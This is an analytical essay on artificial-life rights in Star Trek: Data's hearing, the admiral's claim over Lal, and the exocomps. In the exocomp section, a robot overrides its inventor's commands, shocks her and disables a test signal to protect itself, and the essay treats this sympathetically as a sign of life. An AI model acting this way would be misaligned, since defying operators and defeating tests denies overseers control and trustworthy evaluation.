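# Artificial life under Starfleet, from Lal and the exocomps to the ban on synthetics

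## Starfleet, Data and the hearing that came first

Star Trek is an American science fiction franchise that Gene Roddenberry created for television in 1966. It now includes a dozen series and thirteen films, most of them about starship crews a few centuries from now. Artificial beings appear from the first series onward, often as a danger for the crew to defeat. In 1987 a new series, *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, included an android among its regular characters and made him a Starfleet officer. He was now the crew's colleague, and several later series returned to the question of what Starfleet and its parent government owe to beings like him.

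The fan-maintained encyclopedia Memory Alpha applies the term "artificial lifeform" to any automaton with artificial intelligence, sentient or not. The category includes androids, which are artificial beings in human form; holograms, which are program-controlled projections of light and force; and exocomps, which are small flying repair robots. By the end of the 24th century, characters use the word "synthetic", or "synth", mainly for androids.

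### The institutions and the two officers

The United Federation of Planets, usually called the Federation, is the union whose council and laws govern most of the characters. Starfleet is its exploratory and military service, with its own academy, admirals, captains and legal officers. Its two roles sometimes conflict, because it looks for unfamiliar life but also expects its members to go where it posts them. Much of the trouble in these stories arises because an artificial being who joins Starfleet is both a discovery and a subordinate.

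The Daystrom Institute is the Federation's research body for artificial minds. It is named after Richard Daystrom, the inventor in a 1968 episode whose experimental computer attacked Starfleet ships. Keith DeCandido (2011) points out in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* that the institute is first mentioned in the same episode as Data's hearing. The institute works closely with Starfleet. Bruce Maddox, its associate chair of robotics, is also a Starfleet commander, and when he wants an officer for his laboratory, an admiral signs the transfer. Decades later in the story, scientists at the institute build the A500, a mass-produced android labourer that Starfleet uses in its shipyards on Mars.

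Data is the android of *The Next Generation*. His maker, Noonien Soong, gave him a positronic brain, a fictional technology that other researchers in the series try and fail to reproduce. A Starfleet crew found him and switched him on. According to Memory Alpha, they told him he was only a sophisticated machine in human form. He still applied to Starfleet Academy. TrekCore's *Episode Trivia* records that one member of the evaluation committee, Maddox, opposed him on the ground that he was not sentient. The others let Data in, and by the time of the hearing he is a lieutenant commander with four decorations.

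Starfleet's failure to settle Data's status before the hearing is less of a plot error than it seems. WikiTrek's *The Measure of a Man*, an episode entry in an Italian fan encyclopedia, lists it among the plot's inconsistencies because the Academy would surely have dealt with the matter when he enrolled. But a committee can admit a candidate without stating what he is, and a service can then promote and decorate him for years without stating it either. Nobody needs an answer until somebody wants to do something to him that would be unthinkable with a human officer.

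Jean-Luc Picard commands the starship *Enterprise*, on which Data serves. He argues for artificial beings in several of the later disputes too, and *Star Trek: Picard* (2020–2023), the series that contains the ban on synthetics, follows him in old age. But when Maddox's request arrived, Picard told Data that he had to weigh Starfleet's interests, since success might allow the construction of many more androids. Data pointed out that the artificial eyes of Geordi La Forge, the ship's engineer, outperform natural ones, and asked why Starfleet did not require every human officer to have his eyes replaced. Picard had no answer, and Data concluded that the demand fell on him because he was not human. His argument does not depend on a theory of consciousness. If a benefit to the service does not justify operating on the other officers, Starfleet needs a reason why it would justify taking Data apart.

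### What the hearing decided

The hearing takes place in "The Measure of a Man" (1989), the first television script by Melinda Snodgrass, a former attorney. Maddox wanted to dismantle Data in order to copy him. Data judged the procedure unsafe and resigned from Starfleet to escape it, but Maddox claimed that Data couldn't resign because he was Starfleet's property. Phillipa Louvois, the legal officer in charge, first agreed with Maddox, but reversed herself after Picard challenged her and she held a formal hearing. Her closing speech, reproduced on WikiTrek, calls Data a machine, denies that he is Starfleet's property and rules that he "has the freedom to choose". Data immediately refused the procedure, and Maddox said that he would cancel the transfer.

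Louvois upheld Data's right to refuse without finding that he is sentient. Maddox had defined sentience for the court as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. According to DeCandido, Picard quickly proved the first two, then asked what would follow if Data had even a little of the third. Nobody in the room could measure consciousness. Louvois recast the issue as whether Data has a soul, admitted that she did not know whether he had one or whether she did herself, and left him free to explore the question. His right to refuse therefore rests on her uncertainty about his mind and on Picard's warning that if Maddox succeeded there would be thousands of Datas, and that wrongly ruling Data to be property would make them a race of slaves.

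Both characters and people outside the stories have tended to remember a broader ruling than the hearing produced. Memory Alpha quotes a passage from a later series, *Star Trek: Voyager*, in which the engineer B'Elanna Torres describes Data as the one sentient artificial lifeform in Federation society and adds that people treat him like any human. TrekCore's entry on Louvois includes Data's sentience in the question before her, which fairly describes the argument but is misleading about the outcome.

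The script of December 1988 might have prevented some of this. It includes a scene, printed on WikiTrek but absent from the broadcast episode, in which Data objects to Picard's whole strategy. Data says that he is a machine and that he does not see how anyone can deny it. Picard replies that the law recognizes many things without flesh and blood as people, and calls this "a little legal fiction". In real law, for example, companies can own property and sue, though nobody supposes that they have minds. On that view, a court can grant legal standing for a purpose without settling the facts about consciousness. The broadcast episode keeps an outcome that fits this view but leaves out Picard's explanation.

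### How much of a ruling it was

Marie Brownhill argues in *Disassemble, DEAD! Measure of a Man Revisited* that Louvois's court had no jurisdiction over Data's personhood, because a military legal officer has authority only over matters fit for a military tribunal, and not even Maddox accused Data of breaking a regulation. She is equally critical of the authority behind Louvois's first decision, the "Acts of Cumberland", a fictional statute of the early 21st century. It predates the Federation by more than a hundred years, so a Federation court might find it persuasive but would hardly have to follow it.

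The point about jurisdiction is strong if Louvois was declaring who counts as a person. It is weaker if she was deciding only whether an officer may resign and whether the service owns what it claims to own, which sound like ordinary questions for a military lawyer. In *Star Trek 60th*, an anniversary episode of a podcast by lawyers, Gilliland, Huppert and Chatterjee also place the proceeding nearer to a civil case than to a criminal one, and Chatterjee compares it to an examination of mental fitness. Even so, a later court could easily find reasons in the procedure to set the decision aside. The new legal office had no staff, so Louvois made William Riker, Picard's first officer and Data's friend, argue for Maddox by threatening to rule summarily against Data if he refused. DeCandido adds that Riker never gets to cross-examine Maddox or make a closing argument.

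Brownhill thinks Louvois clearly meant her ruling to set a precedent for the whole Federation, and the argument about thousands of future androids makes little sense otherwise. But the order, as worded, frees only Lieutenant Commander Data. One year later in the story, Starfleet lays claim to Lal, the android daughter Data has built.

The ship's holographic Doctor gets a similar result in "Author, Author", a 2001 episode of *Voyager*. A publisher issues his novel against his wishes and argues that a hologram has no rights in his own work. The arbitrator extends the legal definition of "artist" to cover the Doctor and orders the copies recalled, as Lauren Busser recounts in *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright* (2020). But he refuses to classify the Doctor as a person, according to Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* (2019).

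Outside such proceedings, the characters who decide the fate of artificial beings rarely act as judges. An admiral orders an android's removal, an officer refuses to let others treat robots as expendable, and an inventor promises to stop thinking of her machines as simple tools, at least until she knows what they are. The Federation passes a law. These actions protect or endanger artificial beings in very different ways, which is obscured when viewers and reference works group them all as android rights, as they often do.

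An order lasts until a superior countermands it or the person behind it gives up, as Maddox did. A refusal helps only while the officer who refuses is present and keeps his post. A promise binds only the person who made it, and the next engineer may never have heard of it. A law covers beings who were not involved in any dispute, including some who do not yet exist, and only another act of government can undo it. Louvois's decision falls somewhere between these, because she gave reasons in open court, as a judge would, but ruled on only one individual.

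### Dates and canon

The table puts the main cases in story order.

| Case | Where it appears | Story year | First broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data's hearing | *The Next Generation*, "The Measure of a Man" | 2365 | 1989 |
| The claim on Lal | *The Next Generation*, "The Offspring" | 2366 | 1990 |
| The dispute over the exocomps | *The Next Generation*, "The Quality of Life" | 2369 | 1992 |
| The Doctor's arbitration | *Voyager*, "Author, Author" | about 2377 | 2001 |
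| The attack on Mars and the ban | *Picard*, first season | 2385 | 2020 |
| The repeal of the ban | *Picard*, "Et in Arcadia Ego, Part 2" | 2399 | 2020 |
| The inquiry into Zora, a ship's computer | *Discovery*, "...But to Connect" | 32nd century | 2021 |

The years for Lal and the Doctor follow from the convention that one season covers about one year of the story.

Two series set in the years before the ban came out after the episodes that introduced it. The first season of *Picard* had shown the ban in full by the end of March 2020. *Star Trek: Lower Decks*, an animated comedy that begins in 2380, started that August, and *Star Trek: Prodigy*, which begins in 2383, followed in 2021. The writers of both series already knew that the ban was coming. In *Lower Decks*, an artificial being holds a Starfleet rank in the early 2380s, a position that the ban would soon put in doubt. Nobody had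 written that position when *Picard* introduced the ban, so its absence from *Picard*'s first season is not evidence that the Federation had considered such officers and dismissed their claims.

Canon is the body of work that the makers treat as the official story, and it determines which events count as having happened. Memory Alpha defines it as all released television series and films. It quotes Paula Block, who oversaw product development for the rights holder, giving the same rule in 2007 and excluding licensed books and comics. Licensed works are novels, comics and games that the studio approves for sale. They follow the series, but the series' writers don't have to follow them and freely contradict them.

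What counts as canon has changed over time. Paramount removed the 1970s animated series from canon in 1988 and later restored it. Between 2006 and 2010 the official website carried a statement, preserved in Ex Astris Scientia's *What is Canon?*, that canon is not fixed for good. A writer for the new series co-wrote the *Picard — Countdown* comics of late 2019, which show Picard's part in the evacuation of Romulan space before the attack on Mars. Den of Geek's *Which Star Trek Books Are Canon?* argues that her involvement makes it reasonable to count them as canon. But under Block's rule, a detail from the comics becomes canon only if a series or film repeats it on screen.

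The difference between licensed novels and screen canon can change the legal history. In DeCandido's licensed novel *Articles of the Federation*, the Federation Council hears a case about B-4, an android Soong built before Data. An older Maddox, who once wanted to disassemble Data, defends B-4's right not to be disassembled. No such case appears on screen, and the first episode of *Picard* shows B-4 dismantled in a drawer at the Daystrom Institute.

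## The custody claim over Data's daughter Lal

Lal is the android Data builds in "The Offspring", an episode of *The Next Generation* that first aired on 12 March 1990, about a year after "The Measure of a Man", the episode about Data's own hearing. An admiral comes to take her away for research, and Data and Captain Picard refuse to give her up. She dies without a hearing, before anyone above them can decide who is right. Most of the episode follows Data as he learns to be a parent, but the few scenes about the dispute show how little his own hearing had settled.

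### An invention or a child

After returning from a cybernetics conference, Data spends his off-duty hours for two weeks in a locked laboratory, building an android. At the conference he learned of submicron matrix transfer, a new technique that lets him copy pathways from his own positronic brain into another. According to Memory Alpha, he began the programming there and told no one on the ship. La Forge points out that nobody has managed anything like it since Soong built Data. Data names the android Lal, from the Hindi for "beloved", and introduces it to his friends as his child.

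Picard complains that he would have liked to be consulted. Data replies that he has not noticed anyone else on board consulting the captain about procreation. Picard has no answer, as with Data's earlier question about La Forge's eyes. In the corridor, Picard tells Deanna Troi, the ship's counselor, that Lal is an invention, though an extraordinary one, and that he fails to see how a five-foot android with the strength of ten men can be a child. Troi asks why biology should decide that and technology should not, and reminds him that he has never been a parent.

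The custody claim depends largely on whether Lal is an invention or a person. *Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard, 2011), a law-review article about artificial beings that claim to be persons, starts from John Locke's view that each of us owns himself and the fruits of his labour. On that view, if Lal is an invention, she is the fruit of Data's labour, and the only question is whether she belongs to him or to Starfleet, whose laboratory he used. If she is a person, she belongs to herself and Data is at most her guardian. Picard's first instinct would have made this a dispute about property, where Starfleet's case was strongest.

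Picard soon changes his position. When Data offers to switch Lal off as an apology, Picard angrily replies that Data can't turn a new life on and off like a machine. Data later switches her off while she is mid-sentence, because she is asking more questions than he can handle. No human parent has that power, and it would have made a better argument against Data than several the admiral used. By the time Starfleet first calls about Lal, Picard is explaining that he respects Data's view of her as his child. The m0vie blog's review (2014) describes this as part of a longer change, since in the first season Picard had let another officer publicly question Data's reliability.

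### Haftel's case for taking her

Admiral Anthony Haftel is a research scientist at a Daystrom Institute annex on the planet Galor IV. He orders the *Enterprise* to hold position until he arrives, and has the authority to take Lal back with him if he is not satisfied. Picard soon decides that Haftel has come to justify an opinion he already holds.

Haftel thinks Lal may be the next important step in artificial intelligence, and that a mistake early in her development might be impossible to repair. He therefore wants specialists to manage that development through controlled procedures and in effective isolation. As Shapiro recounts in an essay titled *The Offspring*, Haftel also argues that Data has never mastered human norms, so he cannot tell whether Lal is learning good ones, and that she may end up imitating him instead of humans. Haftel then finds her serving drinks in Ten Forward, the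 ship's bar, where Data has placed her under the supervision of its host, Guinan. He is indignant that a being capable of sixty trillion calculations a second is working as a cocktail waitress.

Haftel's best argument, which has nothing to do with Data's parenting, is that the only two androids of Soong's type should not live on the same starship. Tim Lynch singles it out in *The Offspring*, a review he posted online within a week of the broadcast, noting that "one lucky shot from a Romulan" could destroy both. Data had told Picard that he built Lal partly because he was the last of his kind and would be lost forever if anything happened to him. DeCandido, reviewing the episode for Reactor, points out that Haftel uses this reason against him. If Lal exists so that Data's kind will survive an accident, it makes little sense to keep her where the same accident would kill her.

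Haftel gives two kinds of reasons for taking Lal from Data and doesn't seem to notice the difference. He says that she needs wider experience and better guidance, which concerns her own good, but he also argues from what Starfleet would lose or gain. An official who wants to remove a child from her father would normally have to show that this serves the child's interests, and a possible advance in artificial intelligence isn't one of them.

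Shapiro thinks the research interest extended beyond Lal, because success with her could have allowed Starfleet to mass-produce sentient androids for its own use. Picard had warned of this at Data's hearing. David R. George III explored the idea in "The Embrace of Cold Architects", a licensed short story set in an alternative history. In Memory Alpha's summary, Soong repairs Lal, the Federation learns from her how to build stable androids and starts producing android soldiers, and Data destroys the prototypes to keep them from becoming slaves. The story is not canon, but it is a fair guess at where Haftel's programme might have led.

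Shapiro also connects Haftel's fears with Richard Daystrom, who had worked alone on his disastrous computer, as Data did on Lal. The comparison is a decent argument for letting other experts look at Data's work, but it doesn't obviously support moving Lal into isolation. If the danger is that she will imitate Data instead of humans, as Haftel worries, a crowded bar seems a better place for her than a research annex.

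### The answers from Data and Picard

When Picard tells him that Starfleet wants to move Lal but not him, Data takes a moment to see that Admiral Haftel is questioning his ability as a parent. Data asks whether Haftel has children. Picard believes so, and Data wonders how much experience Haftel had when his first child was born. The reply rules out inexperience as a ground for removing Lal, since every first-time parent is inexperienced. It is weaker against the worry about irreparable mistakes, because Data, unlike most first-time parents, had to design his child's brain.

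Picard first proposes a compromise, asking Haftel to let Lal stay with Data during her formative years and transfer her when she is ready for other tasks. Haftel refuses and asks whether Picard seriously thinks they are breaking up a family. Picard answers that Data and Lal are living, sentient beings with rights that he helped define.

Haftel then tries to persuade Data that all parents must eventually let their children go, for the children's own good. Data responds mostly by explaining what he owes Lal, and says very little about what anyone owes him. He had hoped she would one day enter Starfleet Academy, as a way of giving something back to the service, but he says that volunteering to give her up, as Haftel asks, would violate every lesson he has learned about human parenting. He argues that the duty to guide her to maturity is his, not Starfleet's, and that nobody can relieve him of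 it.

Haftel then stops asking and orders Data to hand over Lal. Data starts to obey, but Picard countermands the order. He tells Haftel that there are times when "men of good conscience cannot blindly follow orders" and says he will take the matter to the highest level of Starfleet himself. Lynch points out that Picard is risking his career, and that viewers never learn how Haftel would have responded, because Troi then calls to report that something is wrong with Lal.

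At this point, only Picard's refusal protects Lal. He tells Haftel that he will not let him order Data to hand his child to the state "while I am his captain."

### Why Data's hearing did not settle it

Picard overstates the ruling he won when he claims to have defined the rights of androids. Louvois had upheld Data's freedom to refuse disassembly, but had not said what rights an android he built would have.

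Viewers have argued since 2013 on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange about whether Louvois's ruling on Data also covered Lal. Some hold that it covered every sentient android who came after Data, because Picard had told the court that its decision would reach far beyond one android and Louvois had said she was trying to speak to the future. Others reply that Picard was an advocate who would say whatever helped his case, and that only Louvois's words had any force, and those named Lieutenant Commander Data. A third group compares androids with alien species, arguing that the Federation doesn't test every inhabitant of a planet after first contact, so it should not have asked for new proof about Lal. That would be persuasive if Louvois had recognized androids as a people, but she had not.

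One commenter describes the position better than either camp, saying that a precedent forces someone to explain why Lal should be denied what Data has, though it does not decide her case. Starfleet would have had to give that explanation if Lal had lived, and it could have pointed to some differences between the two cases.

When Data refused a medical procedure on his own body, he was an officer with a long record and Starfleet treated him as an adult, whereas Lal was about two weeks old. Several contributors on Stack Exchange therefore read the dispute as a guardianship case, in which Lal is a minor and Data's fitness to raise her is in question. One infers that the Federation must have the power to remove children from unfit guardians, but admits when another user asks that he has no evidence from elsewhere in the series.

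Even the word "minor" fits Lal badly. Through Data, she has access to the sum of human knowledge, but she still has to learn how to catch a ball. When he sends her to the ship's school, she is too advanced for the younger children and too awkward for the older ones, and the children are afraid of her. Any rule that sets a person's liberty by age would give a strange result in her case.

Data's dispute with Maddox arose because Data held a Starfleet commission, but Lal has never enlisted. Shapiro says that Haftel invokes Starfleet Research's standard procedures, but it is not clear why these would apply to a civilian. Haftel avoids this problem by giving the order to Data, who must obey admirals. Lal would be transferred on an order given to someone else, much as equipment would be.

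Haftel's position also differs from Maddox's, which makes the hearing less useful. Maddox had tried to show that Data was not sentient. Haftel, according to Picard, acknowledges the androids' sentience but ignores "their personal liberties and freedom". Theme Ontology's *The Offspring story*, a catalogue entry on the episode's themes, describes Haftel as regarding both androids as brute machines. That fits his manner and his talk of technological progress, but not his appeal to Data as a parent who must learn to let go, since nobody would say that to a machine. I think Picard's description is closer to the truth.

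Conceding that Lal is sentient does little to weaken Haftel's claim, because human children are sentient and adults still decide where they live. Haftel could accept everything Picard had argued at the hearing and still take Lal.

### What Lal wanted

Theme Ontology's entry raises two questions: whether Data has parental rights over Lal, and whether Lal has the right to choose her own fate. In the episode, either right would support Lal staying with Data, because they both want her to stay. But if Lal had wanted to go to Galor IV, her right to choose would have conflicted with Data's right as a parent to stop her.

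Lal's interview with Haftel is the only time anyone in authority asks for her view. She asks whether she has done something wrong. Haftel tells her that she can learn only so much on a starship, and she agrees, saying she will relocate once she has learned it. He says this is not the conclusion he intended. When he professes respect for Data, she tells him that he doesn't speak of her father with respect. Picard, who has been trying to present the move favorably, finally asks what she wants, and she says she wants to stay on the *Enterprise*. Shapiro reports that Haftel calls her contributions adversarial and wants her to use better judgment about which thoughts she voices.

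Hubbard's article offers a way to weigh Lal's side of the dispute. He proposes that the law should treat an artificial being as a person if it has three capacities: it can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication; it has a sense of itself and cares about carrying out a plan for its life; and it can live in a community with others based on at least mutual self-interest. Lal easily meets the first criterion. For the second, she shows a sense of herself when she asks Data why she is herself instead of someone else, and her answer to Haftel about learning everything on board before moving on is a plan, though a short one. The evidence that she can live in a community is weaker. School was a failure, and although she lasted longer in Ten Forward, she once pulled Commander Riker over the bar there and kissed him.

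Hubbard argues that a being who passes the test has a right to self-ownership unless there is a very good reason to withhold it. If Lal passed, that right would defeat any claim that she was Starfleet's property. It would not by itself settle where a very young person should live, and it would be awkward for Data, because his ability to switch Lal off is hard to reconcile with her owning herself.

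Hubbard illustrates the problem with a university computer system that announces it is a person and refuses to remain property. Lal, by contrast, says only where she wants to live, and leaves it to Picard to say what she is and what she is entitled to.

Picard does speak for Lal to some extent. His reference to living, sentient beings covers both her and Data, and he asked for her wishes when Haftel had not. But the compromise he offered would have had Lal move on to other tasks after her formative years, with no mention of her consent. His final refusal is about Data, as a man whom the state orders to give up his child, and it mentions Lal only as that child.

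This defence is weak because it depends on Data's willingness to press his claim as a parent, and as an officer he is expected to obey orders. He says that no one can relieve him of his duty to Lal, but when an admiral orders the transfer, he goes to carry it out before Picard speaks. If Lal's own wish had carried any weight, it would still have counted against the transfer after Data gave way.

Lal makes one large decision about herself. Data built her without a sex or a finished appearance. On the holodeck, a room that simulates environments, she goes through several thousand possibilities and narrows them to four before choosing to look like a human woman, and Data follows her choice. The critic David Greven, quoted on the m0vie blog, objects that the options are only male or female and that Lal feels inadequate until she picks one. This does limit her freedom, but she still has more say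 over her appearance than anyone allows her over where she lives.

### From Lal's story to Data's

René Echevarria's original script gave Lal a larger role. He wrote it without a commission and titled it "Bloodlines". In his account, quoted on Memory Alpha, Data was the father and the ship's computer was the mother, and the two argued about how to raise her. The Ferengi, a species of profit-seeking traders, also posed a threat, and according to the m0vie blog, the climax involved a computer virus.

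The studio had a reader's report on the script by 27 October 1989. Four days later the producer David Livingston wrote a disapproving memo about it. Michael Piller, who ran the writing staff, liked the script enough to go ahead, and money was one of his reasons. The series was over budget and behind schedule, and a story set entirely aboard the ship, with one main guest star and hardly any effects, could save money and time. The story also suited Jonathan Frakes, who plays Riker, as his first job as a director.

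Piller thought the script was excellent but had the wrong subject. It was all about the new android, he recalled, but "It's got to be about Data." He wanted to show Data coping with being a parent, which viewers could identify with, particularly once outside forces threatened the child. Echevarria had two weeks to write a second draft, but the result disappointed the staff. Shooting was only days away, so Piller and Melinda Snodgrass rewrote it. StarTrek.com's *"The Offspring"... 26 Years Later* (2016) also credits Gene Roddenberry and the producer Rick Berman with helping to shape it. Echevarria kept the sole writing credit.

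Eruditorum Press' *Reproductive futurism*, a critical essay on the episode, gives a mixed assessment of Piller's rule that every story must be about the regular cast. It praises the staff for leaving their names off the script so that a freelancer kept his fee, but regrets that the rule can push guest characters aside, since helping them grow was one of the things the series did well. I think the rule also partly explains the legal argument, because a writer who wants an episode about a threatened father will give the captain a speech about fathers. Leonard Crofoot, who played Lal before she chose her final appearance, described the part to StarTrek.com as "a child that is a separate being with its own life", which is closer to the Lal that Echevarria seems to have started with.

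Snodgrass disliked the project, which she found "fairly obvious and tired and stupid", too similar to her own "The Measure of a Man" and too soon after it. She is right that the plots are similar: a scientist from the Daystrom Institute wants an android, Starfleet backs him, and Picard makes a speech. While DeCandido was watching the episode for his review, his housemates complained that the plot made no sense because Picard had already won this argument. He answers that changing a law does not change attitudes, and compares the androids with former slaves in the American South during Reconstruction. He may be giving the first ruling too much credit. Even without prejudice, Haftel could have found that no law required him to leave Lal where she was.

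Paul Joseph and Sharon Carton, law professors at Nova University, published a study of the series' legal system in the *University of Toledo Law Review* in 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawyering at Warp Speed* reports that the study began as a joke and became serious when they found that the episodes treated legal issues consistently. One question the newspaper highlights is whether Data is entitled to human rights as a sentient being. Lal's case would have been harder, because granting Data those rights does not settle who may make decisions for a young android.

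### Whether Haftel was right about the risk

Haftel had warned of mistakes that could not be repaired, and within days Lal died of one. Her death makes it harder to side entirely with Picard. Data had worked in secret, using a technique he had only just learned, and had not asked any colleague to check it. There was also a warning sign in Ten Forward, when Lal used the contraction "I've". Data has never been able to use contractions, and he could not explain how she had exceeded his abilities. A team of specialists might have stopped to investigate.

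After the interview, Lal goes to Troi, frightened, and Troi is startled to find that she can sense the fear. Lal then walks back to the laboratory, as Data had programmed her to do if she malfunctioned. Her brain is breaking down in a cascade, each failure setting off another. Haftel, the specialist, offers to help and works beside Data for hours, but whenever they repair one pathway another collapses, and they can't save her.

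The cause of Lal's death is disputed. One contributor on Stack Exchange thinks Haftel frightened her to death while trying to kidnap her, and calls it felony murder. Lynch, who admits that he is reading between the lines, thinks the transfer from Data's brain had never fully worked and that her use of a contraction and her fear were both symptoms. Shapiro attributes the breakdown to the emergence of emotion itself, and only partly to the threatened separation. A reader of DeCandido's review recalls that Rayna, an android in the original 1960s series, also died in her first emotional crisis.

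The order of events favours Lynch's reading, or something like it, because the first anomaly came before Haftel had met Lal. His visit probably hastened her collapse. But if any strong feeling could have started it, the annex on Galor IV would have been no safer, and Lal would have gone there alone and afraid. Haftel was right that Data should have had help, but it doesn't follow that Lal had to be taken from him. Sending both of them to Galor IV would have given the experts their access without separating them.

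Haftel also argues that one lucky Romulan shot could destroy both Data and Lal if they stay together on the *Enterprise*. A contributor on Stack Exchange replies that having two androids aboard carries no more risk than having one, but this overlooks the chance of losing both at once. The better reply is that the *Enterprise* carries families. Lal's schoolmates face the same danger from the Romulans, and Starfleet hasn't tried to remove them. If the danger is acceptable for the other children, Haftel needs a reason why it is unacceptable for Lal, and his reason is that she would be harder to replace.

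DeCandido calls Haftel a "straw bad guy" and thinks Nicolas Coster plays him without much conviction. Several of his readers disagree, and nearly all of them mention the scene in which Haftel comes out of the laboratory close to tears and tells the others that Lal won't survive much longer. He describes how Data's hands moved faster than he could see as Data tried to stay ahead of each breakdown, and says, "He refused to give up." Lynch thought only something this serious could have believably changed the admiral's mind.

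Haftel has come to see that Data is a father. He says nothing about whether Lal should have had a say in where she lived, and he does not withdraw his order. Inside, Lal tells Data that she loves him. He says he wishes he could feel it with her, and she answers that she will feel it for both of them. Data transfers her memories into his own brain, from which they will eventually pass to another android, and returns to his post on the bridge. Lal's death makes the order moot, so Picard never has to take the case to Starfleet Command.

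## The exocomps, from mining tools to Starfleet officers

Three years after Lal's death, Data takes up the cause of the exocomps, flying repair robots that are much less like people than she was. They appear in "The Quality of Life", an episode of *The Next Generation* that first aired on 16 November 1992. Unlike Data and Lal, exocomps have no face or voice and can't say what they want, so the crew has to judge them by what they do. Data eventually risks two officers' lives based on that judgment.

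The exocomps' inventor, Dr. Farallon, runs an experimental mine from a space station above the planet Tyrus VIIa. The *Enterprise* has come to decide whether the mine's new technology, a beam called a particle fountain, is worth using elsewhere. DeCandido complains that the episode never makes clear how the fountain mines anything. The fountain is late and over budget, so Farallon is reluctant to lose the exocomps, her best workers.

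According to Memory Alpha, she started with a common industrial servo mechanism and spent several years modifying it. Each exocomp carries a small replicator, a device that makes objects on demand, which it uses to make whatever tool a job requires. It also forms new circuit pathways as it works, and so learns from experience much as Data does. With an exocomp's help, Data completes fourteen tasks on the station in under an hour, which he estimates would have taken two engineers more than nine hours.

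### The conduit and the burnt-out circuit

The exocomp's next job is to seal a plasma conduit. It flies into the access tunnel but comes out without doing the work. When Farallon tries to send it back in, it blocks her commands and overloads her control pad, which gives her a shock. Seconds later the conduit explodes with enough force to destroy anything in the tunnel.

Farallon thinks the exocomp has broken down. The circuit that connected it to her pad has burnt out, and the number of new pathways has risen by 632 percent. She has seen exocomps produce masses of random pathways and then shut down, and has had to erase them and start again. If she is right, the timing was luck. But La Forge remarks that the exocomp somehow seemed to know what was coming, and Data points out that the new pathways don't appear to interfere with the original circuitry.

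Data takes the exocomp to his quarters, runs a full diagnostic and finds it working normally. Its logs show that it burnt out the circuit itself and repaired it two hours later, when it was safely aboard the *Enterprise*. This is strong evidence against a random breakdown, because a machine that had failed for good would not have repaired itself once the danger was over. It also means that some of the exocomps Farallon had erased may have been working properly.

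An automatic safeguard would also fit the logs. Some circuit breakers cut the power when the current becomes dangerous and reset themselves afterwards, and nobody thinks they value their lives. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* similarly objects that the *Enterprise* has fail-safes that prevent its destruction, so by Data's standard the ship would count as alive many times over. It accuses Data of "robomorphism" because he believes in a machine that learns the way he does.

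The comparison with fail-safes is imperfect because engineers install fail-safes on purpose, while Farallon, who built the exocomp, thought its behaviour was a fault. If the exocomp was protecting itself, it had probably learnt to. Learning to protect itself is more interesting than what a circuit breaker does, but it's still modest evidence of a mind, since fairly simple animals also learn to avoid harm.

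### Looking for a definition of life

Data asks the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, to define life. She gives the textbook answer that life is what enables plants and animals to take in food, get energy from it, grow, adapt to their surroundings and reproduce. They soon find that this definition wrongly includes fire and crystals and excludes Data. He wants to know what happened between the time he was a collection of parts in Soong's laboratory and the time he became alive. He also describes himself as alone in the universe and unable to reproduce, but DeCandido notes that this ignores Lal.

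Crusher replies that people struggle all their lives to answer the question and that the struggle is what matters. Memory Alpha's summary has her conclude that life lies in the struggle to maintain it, with self-preservation as an example. The dialogue that Doux Reviews quotes doesn't support this, because there she means the struggle to find an answer. If Memory Alpha were right, Data would have a doctor's support for treating self-preservation as the mark of life, but he chose that test himself.

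Data goes to the station and asks Farallon to stop using the exocomps because he has reason to think they are alive. Picard calls a meeting, which Farallon attends reluctantly. She accuses Data of anthropomorphizing the exocomps. She argues that Soong set out to create an artificial life form, whereas she set out to make tools.

A maker's intention is poor evidence of what she has made. In "Evolution" (1989), the doctor's son Wesley accidentally turns nanites, microscopic robots, into a new form of life. *The Quality of Life*, a post on Jerz's Literacy Weblog, recalls that within hours they had a culture with its own language and ethics, and concludes that the exocomp story breaks no new ground. But unlike the nanites, the exocomps can't speak for themselves. A reviewer on Trakt observes that this makes their sentience harder to examine than that of the life forms the crew had met before.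 Someone else has to work out what the exocomps want and speak for them, and may get it wrong.

When Farallon insists that there is a big difference between Data and a tool, Data replies that there is also a big difference between her and a virus, but both are alive. Picard leaves the question open and says the crew must examine any possibility, "no matter how slight", that the exocomps are life forms. La Forge suggests threatening the exocomp's survival again to see what happens.

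### The simulated danger

To test whether the exocomp will protect itself, the crew gives it a small repair job in one of the *Enterprise*'s service tunnels, and La Forge programs a signal that imitates an approaching plasma explosion. The exocomp should leave if it is protecting itself. Out of the crew's sight, it starts to go, stops, turns back and, after a pause, continues the repair. It is still inside when the explosion would have come, and the crew concludes that it has failed. Farallon says she knew this would happen.

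Data repeats the test thirty-four times, and each time the exocomp keeps working until he calls it back and resets it. On the thirty-fifth, he is talking to Crusher and forgets to call it back. The exocomp comes out anyway, carrying a different tool from the one it took in. The logs show that it had used the new tool to switch off the false signal. Crusher says that it hadn't failed the test but "saw right through it".

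Data had missed the evidence because he recalled the exocomp when the simulated overload occurred, which ended each trial before the exocomp could deal with the signal. The thirty-four identical failures were therefore much weaker proof than they had seemed.

Without the second tool, no result could have counted against Data's theory. He could have read flight as self-preservation, and staying as a sign that the exocomp might have seen through the trick. The tool gives him a reason to think it did see through the trick. A sceptic could still answer that the exocomp is a repair robot and was only fixing a faulty alarm. But this doesn't explain why it turned to leave before it went back to work, which looks more like a machine that detected a danger and then reassessed it.

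Even so, a commenter at Jammer's Reviews who likes the episode points out that the exocomp had only avoided failing the test. To learn whether it would save itself, the crew would have had to put it in real danger, which would have been cruel if Data was right that it was alive.

### Riker's order and Data's refusal

Picard is touring the station with La Forge when the fountain becomes unstable and radiation starts to leak. Most of the staff beam to the *Enterprise*, but the two officers stay behind to help one of Farallon's workers, who dies. By then the radiation is too strong for the transporter to lock on to them. La Forge puts up a force field, and Data calculates that even with it they have 22 minutes. Farallon tells Riker, now in command, that a shuttle would take too long, and Data says it would take at least 65 minutes to adjust a torpedo precisely enough to disrupt the particle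 stream.

Farallon then proposes using the exocomps as bombs. Their power cells would explode inside the stream, and she could have them ready in a couple of minutes. But the exocomps might refuse, as the first one had, so she would have to disconnect their command pathways. DeCandido likens this to a lobotomy. Riker approves the plan over Data's objections.

Farallon had told the meeting that exocomps were tools, yet her plan has to allow for their refusal. She could still describe the disconnection as the kind of safety override that engineers sometimes use on ordinary machines in an emergency.

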